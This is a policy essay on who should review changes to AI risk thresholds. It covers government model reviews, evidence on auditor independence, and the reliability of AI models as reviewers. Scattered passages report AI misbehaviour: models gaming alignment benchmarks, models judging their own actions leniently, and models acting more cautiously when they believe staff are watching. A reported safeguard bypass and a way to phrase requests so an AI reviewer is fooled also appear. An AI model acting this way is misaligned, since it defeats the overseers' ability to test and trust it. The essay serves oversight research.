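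According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress and supported by OpenAI, would embed outside evaluators in the leading companies. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override parts of state law and, critics say, make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Overriding state law could remove California's duty to justify changes unless the federal law included its own.

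### The US government's unpublished thresholds

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing new models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. Outsiders therefore can't know which capabilities lead to a review or what result would make the government object.

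The government has shown that it can stop a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards about a day earlier. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

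An outsider with this power can refuse a release even if the developer's framework permits it. In effect, the government has added a second threshold that the developer can't loosen. But nobody outside the government can tell when officials move that threshold, or whether they apply the same one to every company. Rasser notes that three months before the order, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over restrictions the company wanted on the use of its models. The two events may be unrelated, but without published criteria Anthropic couldn't show that the government had treated it differently from other companies.

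De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, and wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping their testing methods secret. Companies could then tell whether a model would need review, and the public would notice if the government loosened a threshold. American export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on the length of encryption keys and the performance of computer hardware. A public limit encourages companies to aim just below it, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China to fit the export rules of 2022. But the government could respond by lowering the limit, as it did for those chips in 2023.

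Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with purpose-written emergency powers and safeguards against capture by the industry. Such an agency might have had an alternative to an order that took two models offline worldwide.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Casper, Singh and others collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. They counted 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of a specific fix that the company attributed to the finding. Policymakers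 took up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

This test is strict because it counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 would remain, or 43% of the significant findings. The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a problem was fixed, though it can't show how often companies ignore evaluators. Without knowing whether problems were fixed, an evaluator has no good basis for endorsing a looser threshold later.

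Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. Publishing findings works only if customers, investors or politicians react. Unlike most evaluators, METR reviews Anthropic's reports repeatedly, so it can check whether the company has dealt with its earlier objections. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the fixes, like those in the food, drug and transport industries.

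Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts have told Reuters casts doubt on the reviewers' independence. Anthropic responds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of its evaluators, Accenture, also works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release.

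Access also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release but gave it four, and SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. *Tying Tech to the Mast*, a Just Security article, similarly argues that evaluators need independence, information, money and enough clout to enforce their decisions.

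The embedded schemes partly address the complaint about time, since Apollo has four months and METR's staff have continuing access to Anthropic's systems. But neither company has promised to act on what the evaluators find, so the complaint about their lack of influence remains.

A different objection is that reviewers don't yet know how to do the job. Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment benchmarks may just have learned to pass them. Cotra would rather the evidence be public than have everyone rely on the private judgement of a few experts.

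Other evaluators are less pessimistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results apply outside the test, but that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks for long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still considers evaluations among the best evidence available.

Immature methods are a good reason not to let a single test result decide whether a company may release a model. But they are no reason to trust the developer's judgement over the reviewer's, because the developer has the same methods. If a risk can't be measured well, nobody can show that a looser threshold would be safe.

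### A common threshold for all developers

Governments could set one threshold for every company instead of reviewing each company's own. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes that Congress set the risk thresholds, directly or through an agency's rules. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI. Developers could argue for looser thresholds but could not adopt them on their own. Private testing organisations with government accreditation would measure models against the thresholds and report to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government would decide what to do about the results, and any organisation that lost its independence would lose its accreditation.

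A common threshold would also make caution cheaper. Suppose that delaying a model costs a developer $100 million, of which $80 million is business that moves to rivals. The model's potential harm, L, is $10 billion, and the developer would bear a tenth of it, so s is 0.1. On its own, the developer prefers to delay only when the risk exceeds

c / (sL) = $100 million / (0.1 × $10 billion) = 10%

If a common threshold also delays the developer's rivals, the developer loses only $20 million, and its preferred threshold falls to 2%. The $80 million was not a loss to society, because other companies would have earned it. An outsider who counted the whole harm would therefore set the threshold at $20 million / $10 billion, or 0.2%.

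Who sets the common threshold therefore matters. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. A shared threshold would keep them from losing business to more reckless rivals. It would also remove an excuse that several frameworks now allow, which is to lower safeguards because a competitor has. But in this example the companies would still choose 2%, ten times too loose, because none of them would bear the full harm. They might also loosen the threshold together, leaving no stricter competitor to show what they had given up.

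Lawmakers have set some common thresholds, but only to decide which companies and models a law covers. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check these numbers. But they measure the computing used to train a model, not its danger, so a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model that falls below them.

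Cotra's objection is particularly strong here. When twelve developers write their own frameworks, comparing them may reveal one developer's mistake, but a mistaken common threshold would apply to every model at once. Making the common threshold a minimum would reduce the damage, since developers who thought it too loose could be stricter.

The threshold could also change if the body that set it changed. Freedman's article responds to a Supreme Court ruling that the president can dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will. Freedman concludes that no agency can be insulated from politics and that it is better to protect the measurements and leave the decisions to elected officials. Protecting the measurements would make test results harder to falsify, but a president who wanted a looser threshold could still appoint officials to write one. A threshold in a statute would be safer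 because only Congress could change it, but Congress might take years to tighten it if it was initially set too high.

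## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside reviewers, much as companies usually choose the firms that audit their accounts and rate their bonds. Economists and psychologists have measured how such arrangements affect reviewers' judgement. Their work also shows that reviewers can be tied to a company in several ways. The company may select them, pay them, be able to dismiss them, or be able to offer them more work later. Reviewers who helped to build a system may also be reluctant to find fault with it. A company can remove one of these ties and leave the others, so it helps to know how each one affects judgement.

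### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who measures pollutants on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system on 473 factories over two years. They picked about half the factories at random and made four changes there:

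- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other factories paid.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

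Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of their airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were 75–100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. Many charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they probably didn't take them all.

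Gujarat already had rules against this, but they had not made the audits reliable. An auditor could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories they had been unable to choose, so the trial had not just attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

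The factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator was most likely to act on honest reports about them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

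The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some not to work on their own. Without checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. With checks but no random assignment, factories would still choose their auditors, so an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency. The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated because the bonus started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but other things could have changed between the two years.

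### Changing who selects the auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the reviewer. Each Italian town must have a professional auditor, or a board of three in larger towns, who advises on the budget and certifies it. Mayors used to choose these auditors, but under a law passed in 2011, a computer draws them at random from a list of qualified accountants. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) covers 5,603 towns, which switched at different times between 2012 and 2015 as their auditors' three-year terms ended. Towns that had switched could therefore be compared with towns that were still waiting. National rules kept auditors' fees within a narrow range before and after the reform.

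Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, by collecting more property tax, not by cutting spending. The gains were larger where the old auditors had been more likely to be under the mayor's influence, for example because they lived in the town. A healthier budget is only indirect evidence of a better audit, but the national government wanted auditors to encourage healthier budgets.

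The reform also took away the mayor's power to reappoint an auditor. Before the reform, a town could not dismiss its auditor mid-term without proving a breach of duty, but 57% of auditors were reappointed, so most had a reason to keep the mayor happy. The reform had a stronger effect in towns whose last auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that the prospect of more work had made auditors lenient. If so, protecting a reviewer from dismissal achieves little while the party under review decides on renewal. An AI evaluator on a four-month contract, such as Apollo's with OpenAI, would face the same pressure if it hoped for another contract.

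The power to select also matters when every reviewer is honest. Suppose the head of accounts in the payments example wants a threshold that is too loose, and any competent auditor has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake. If the head of accounts can consult five auditors and hire whichever one agrees, the chance of finding one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

assuming that the auditors make their mistakes independently. If someone else assigns one auditor, the chance stays at 10%.

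Even a successful reform may not last. In 2019 Italy's larger towns persuaded the national government to let them go back to choosing the heads of their audit boards.

### Changing who pays

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and S&P used to charge investors for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap closed.

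S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, those whose issuers probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. A general change in the bond market can't explain the result, since Moody's was rating the same bonds.

The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, possibly because issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. S&P's ratings may therefore have been too low before 1974. Both studies found that the payer affected the ratings, but they do not agree that issuer payment made them less reliable.

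*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. According to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in one of three trials with other funding.

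Differences in dosage, length and patients did not explain the gap. Publication bias, in which unfavourable results are less likely to be published, contributed to it, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials before they start may overcome this bias. A funder can therefore distort the evidence even if every trial is honest. The same could happen with an AI evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish, as SecureBio needs Anthropic's.

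Changing the payer can also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors benefit from generous ratings too, because regulations require them to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds.

Who owns the reviewer can matter as well. From 2001 to 2010, two investment companies together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which those two had important investments. An evaluator could meet Anthropic's conditions on equity and financial dependence and still share a large investor with Anthropic.

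### Taking a side

Reviewers can favour one side even when they have no financial reason to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in three experiments (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010). In one, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors had nothing to gain either way.

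In another experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' agents' estimates averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million.

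Moore and colleagues paid some agents a fixed fee and others according to how well their client did. A third group could win further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates, but the study had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The agents also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. Asking reviewers whether they feel impartial is therefore a poor safeguard.

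The effect appears to be smaller outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers assigned sides at random. Debaters became more confident in their side and more likely to believe facts that supported it, but the shift was about 21% of the average in laboratory studies. It persisted after an hour of hearing opposing arguments, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove it.

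Group pressure may counteract this kind of bias. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, volunteers playing auditors lost their bias when their groups pressed them to conform to group goals. A profession with strict norms might protect its members in the same way, but a firm whose main goal was to keep its clients could make the bias worse.

None of these studies directly tested reviewers who had helped build what they were reviewing. The closest cases are Moore and colleagues' agents, who advised on the price before giving a supposedly neutral estimate, and the debaters, who had prepared arguments for one side. Some language models also rate their own actions leniently. These findings are a reason to keep anyone who drafted or defended a threshold change from reviewing it, even if they earn nothing from it.

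| Part of the stake | Most direct test | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | Italian towns | The reform also ended reappointment |
| Who pays | S&P's switch in 1974 | Researchers disagree on whether ratings became less accurate |
| Who can dismiss | Gujarat, where factories could not replace their auditors | Three other changes came with it |
| What work may come next | Italian auditors in first and second terms | Vannutelli calls the evidence only suggestive |
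| Whether the reviewer helped to build the system | Moore and colleagues' agents | They gave advice but built nothing |

The evidence from Gujarat applies best to the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold. The regulator had already set the pollution limits, and a second team could repeat each reading. Similarly, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of an AI developer's tests. Deciding where to set the threshold is more like valuing a company. There is no reading to repeat, so a reviewer's bias is harder to detect.

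### What reputation and familiarity are worth

A reviewer that depends on clients may still protect its reputation. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to count for more in markets with only a few large firms. But they note that American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need regulation to keep reporting reliable. Reputation works best when the client wants an accurate report. Most factories in Gujarat wanted a favorable one, and the regulator, which needed accurate reports, wasn't the auditors' client.

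Changing reviewers frequently also has a drawback, because each new reviewer has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who must learn a company's books, may need assignments longer than a year. In AI, when METR reviewed Anthropic's research risks again, it could reuse the company's earlier answers, whereas a new evaluator would have had to start from nothing.

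The Italian reform gives mixed evidence of a trade-off between bias and information. Its benefits increased with the auditors' expertise, which Vannutelli takes as a possible sign of such a trade-off. But in small towns the gains came largely from newcomers who had never audited a town but were otherwise about as experienced as the old auditors. These newcomers seem to have needed general skill more than familiarity with the client.

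Familiarity can also make a reviewer more generous without making it more accurate. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often.

South Korea has tried a compromise in which, since 2019, companies covered by its system choose their own auditors for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* found that these appointments were associated with better financial reporting. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, companies reply that one measure of audit quality had already improved in the year before the regulator's auditor arrived. They argue that the prospect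 of a new auditor was enough, whoever chose it. If they are right, an AI developer could get some of the benefit by agreeing to change evaluators on a fixed date, because the current evaluator would know that a successor would check its work.

The Korean reforms were also expensive. Average audit fees for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, although new rules on minimum audit hours contributed to the increase. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. The cost was small because an audit took only three days of visits a year. Evaluators need far longer to understand a frontier AI model, so replacing an evaluator would cost much more.

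## Who can serve as an independent reviewer, and what does each choice cost?

Every candidate for approving threshold changes has a drawback. The people who know a system best usually work for the company that runs it, and people with no tie to the company depend on it for evidence. The table compares eight typical candidates, but a particular one, such as a well-staffed audit firm or a hurried board, could differ considerably.

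| Reviewer | Stake in a looser threshold | Expertise | Access | Speed | What a bad decision costs the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the agent's model | No money or career, but the agent's blind spots | Broad, weak on open-ended judgement | Whatever the company supplies | Minutes | Nothing |
| Different model | Little, unless its developer has one | Broad, weak on open-ended judgement | Whatever the company supplies | Minutes | Nothing |
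| Person using the agent | Fewer interruptions | Knows the task | The agent's work on screen | Seconds | Their own losses, perhaps their job |
| Separate team in the company | Salary, often shares | High | Nearly everything | Days | Standing inside the company |
| Board or trust | Directors often hold shares, trustees may not | Usually low | What managers report | Weeks | Lawsuits, loss of the seat |
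| Paid audit firm | The next contract | High on procedure, mixed on AI | What the contract allows | Weeks | Lawsuits, lost clients |
| Non-profit evaluator | Continued access | High, but few staff | What the company grants | Weeks | Reputation |
| Government body | None in sales, some in politics | Varies | What the law compels | Months | Public blame, court challenges |

Independence also depends on whom a mistake would hurt. The internal auditor in the payments example is independent enough because the company that employs the auditor also bears the fraud losses. Suppose instead that the agent handled customers' medical records, and that a leak would harm the customers nine times as much as the company. The company would bear a tenth of the harm, and the auditor, whom the company pays, would share some of its reasons for accepting the risk. A reviewer should answer to a group that includes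 the people a mistake would hurt. A company can find such a reviewer among its own staff only when nobody else's interests are at risk.

The person using the agent passes this test if the agent can damage only that person's own files, because the user knows best what the files are worth and bears the whole loss. The user fails if the threshold protects an employer or the public. Inattention is a problem either way, since Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests.

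A separate team in the company has the best combination of expertise and access. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety because of commercial incentives, evaluators' bias and infrequent testing. That goes too far, since an outside evaluator who sees a model for a few weeks before its release misses just as much of what happens afterwards, and in-house reviewers often judge well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that its new model had not reached the AI research threshold and complains that the company's close calls come down to "vibes", but concedes that most of the decisions are good. The more serious weakness of an in-house team is that the people who want a change can rush or overrule the reviewers, as JPMorgan's investment office rushed the bank's model reviewers.

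A board or trust can block a change, but its members meet a few times a year and read what managers give them. They are better suited to setting a ceiling or demanding outside tests before a vote than to checking 300 invoices. An audit firm can check whether a company followed a written rule, but is less useful where the rule is vague, as it is for most dangerous capabilities of AI models. Non-profit evaluators such as METR know those capabilities well but see only what a developer allows. Of the eight kinds of reviewer, only a government body can both compel a developer to hand over evidence and enforce a refusal.

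### Would a second model make the same mistakes?

AI reviewers are the only ones fast enough to check every change to an agent's limits. A copy of the agent's own model that reads the request in a new conversation avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in models rating their own actions. But the copy has the same training, so a forged invoice that fooled the agent may well fool the copy too. The obvious remedy is to use a different model.

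How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often both reviewers err on the same cases. Suppose that each of them wrongly approves a share p of bad changes, and that a change needs both approvals. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both approve a bad change is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of models that judged which of two answers was better, and found an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, which raises that 1% to 3.2%. Two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36–0.39, which raises it to about 4.4%. So even a near-copy as reviewer cuts the error rate by more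 than half, and a different model cuts it somewhat further, but neither gets close to 1%. Judging answers is a different task from judging threshold changes, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under five. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were worth 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families of models were worth only 2.0 to 2.5.

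Models' errors seem to overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Its measure corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone.

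Shared mistakes can also make a judge more lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A reviewer like this would tend to approve a request that rests on a mistake it would have made itself.

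Both studies used multiple-choice questions and mostly models from 2024 or earlier, and neither can show what causes the overlap. Newer work on other tasks also suggests that a model's brand is a poor guide to overlap. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes. The measured overlap did predict the benefit. The combination whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced improved results by 10 points, while the one with the most overlap improved them by 3. The study tested only six combinations. A company could run the same check by giving both models old cases with known outcomes and counting the errors they share.

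Using several different models helps more with finding problems than with voting, because only one model has to catch each problem. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models searched research papers for planted errors. The best of them, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6%, and together they caught 83.3%. However, the combined list also contains every model's false alarms.

Reviewers often rate those false alarms as serious. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that reviewers called 55% of their false alarms major or critical when they checked a different model's work, compared with 28% when a model reviewed its own kind. Some reviewers reported that a tool did not exist, probably because their training data did not cover it. A payments reviewer with old training data might likewise reject a new bank as a fake. A top-tier second model scored about 32% on a measure that penalizes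 both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 28.6% for a review by the original model. That difference could be chance, and the weakest reviewers did no better than the original model.

### Judging without an answer key

AI reviewers are much weaker on questions that nobody can confirm, such as whether a developer has a good reason to reword a threshold, than on questions like whether an invoice was genuine, which a supplier can confirm. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points. Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and the other leading models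 were not distinguishable from chance.

People also needed help with this task. Researchers who scored proposals alone agreed 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, their strong preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. In replies to readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong, one of the researchers accepted that it is fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people who have talked, since the models had no such discussion.

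In November 2026, a rerun removed a shortcut from the test. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that newer models then did worse than older ones, and that OpenAI's scored below chance. He suggests that the models may hold a different research philosophy. If so, the low scores reflect consistent disagreement rather than incompetence. That would hardly reassure a company looking for a reviewer, because the model would bring the same opinions to every request.

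Presentation can mislead models as well. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of experimental designs that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and changed their answers when the order changed. They also favoured designs that were specific, conventional and open about procedure, even when those features contained the flaw. A head of accounts who knew this could get a bad request approved by writing it in that style.

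AI does far better on questions that a measurement can settle. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. An AI reviewer can therefore handle the parts of a request with checkable answers, such as recalculating the harm rate or comparing the gate's log with the bank's statements. A person should judge the reasons for the change.

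### The reviewer who is too careful

A reviewer outside the overseen party may err in the opposite direction. Suppose that the auditor gets the full blame for any fraud but feels only a tenth of the cost of reviews, because the accounts department pays for the clerk. Let k be the share of the review cost that the decision-maker feels and s, as before, the share of the loss. The decision-maker's preferred threshold is

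p = kc / (sL)

With k = 0.1 and s = 1, the auditor's threshold is $0.50 / $10,000, or 0.005%, a tenth of the 0.05% that is best for the company. If 4,000 payments a month have a chance of harm between those two levels, averaging 0.02%, reviewing them costs $20,000 and prevents $8,000 in losses. The company therefore loses $12,000 a month, compared with the $15,000 that the department's loose threshold would have cost.

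The bias arises because some mistakes are easier to see than others. A missed fraud has a date, an amount and a person who let it through, while a needless review leaves nothing for anyone to complain about. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will face an inquiry, but if the official holds back a useful model, the people it would have helped will never know what they missed.

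The company can at least measure this kind of error. The clerk sees every payment above the threshold, so the company can count how many reviews it takes to find one fraud among the lowest-scoring payments in the queue. For $10,000 payments, it should take about 2,000 reviews. If it takes 20,000, the threshold is too strict.

For whole models, a strict reviewer may do less damage. Nobody can estimate the harm from an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so a threshold ten times stricter than the best guess could still be right. A delayed release can also go ahead later.

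### Paying reviewers to be right

According to the formula, the reviewer prefers the correct threshold whenever k equals s, even if both are tiny. But a reviewer who bears only a thousandth of both the review costs and the losses has little reason to work hard. Paying the reviewer for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to work hard without giving them a stake in the overseen party's success.

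Before ruling on a request, the auditor could state the chance f that a random sample of 300 payments from the band will contain a fraud. Somebody else later draws the sample. The auditor's bonus shrinks in proportion to (f − x)², where x is 1 if the sample contains a fraud and 0 if it doesn't. If the auditor really believes that the chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

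This is smallest when f equals q, so the auditor does best by stating an honest estimate. The bonus is the same for correctly forecasting a fraud as for correctly forecasting none, and it doesn't depend on how many payments the agent makes.

The company has to ask the auditor about the whole sample, because frauds are so rare. The chance of finding at least one fraud among 300 payments is 14% if the fraud rate is 0.05%, and 78% if it is 0.5%. An auditor who mistakes one rate for the other adds about 0.41 to their expected penalty. If the company scored the auditor payment by payment, the same mistake would add about 0.00002 per payment.

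An honest forecaster could still be too timid in deciding, so the company should separate forecasting from deciding. The board sets c and L in advance, and the decision comes from comparing the harm rate implied by the auditor's forecast with p* = c / L, so the auditor can't move the cut-off. The accuracy bonus in the Gujarat trial worked on a similar principle.

Forecasts are harder to score for AI developers, because the outcomes that matter most are rare and may take years to appear. Reviewers could instead forecast nearer events, such as whether a second team will reproduce a test result. The UK's AI Security Institute made such a forecast when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the simulated company network it uses as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra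 succeeded in all 12 attempts. One wrong forecast reveals little about the forecasters, but a public record of dozens would show which reviewers to trust and in which direction they tend to err.

### Expertise, friendship and speed

The institute's experience also shows how quickly expert reviewers can fall behind. Once every new model passes a test, the institute can't use it to compare how dangerous the models are and has to build a new one. A regulator that updated its tests once a year would spend much of that year with tests that were no longer useful.

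Few people can do this work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's in every role. Most people with that expertise have probably worked for a developer, and many may own shares in one or hope for a job there. If a reviewing body excluded all of them, it might not be able to tell a good technical argument from a bad one. It would lose less expertise if it excluded only people with a current stake, and let former employees give evidence about their old company but not vote on its thresholds.

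Reviewers who start out independent may not stay that way, because the conversations that inform them also create friendships with staff. Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he warns that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday night staff drinks find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Nobody has measured the effect at an AI company, and the embedded schemes are too new to show it.

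Inside access can distort the tests too. Krywko reports that Transluce found models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised the person. An embedded evaluator should therefore run some tests under an ordinary user's identity.

### Panels, deadlines and appeals

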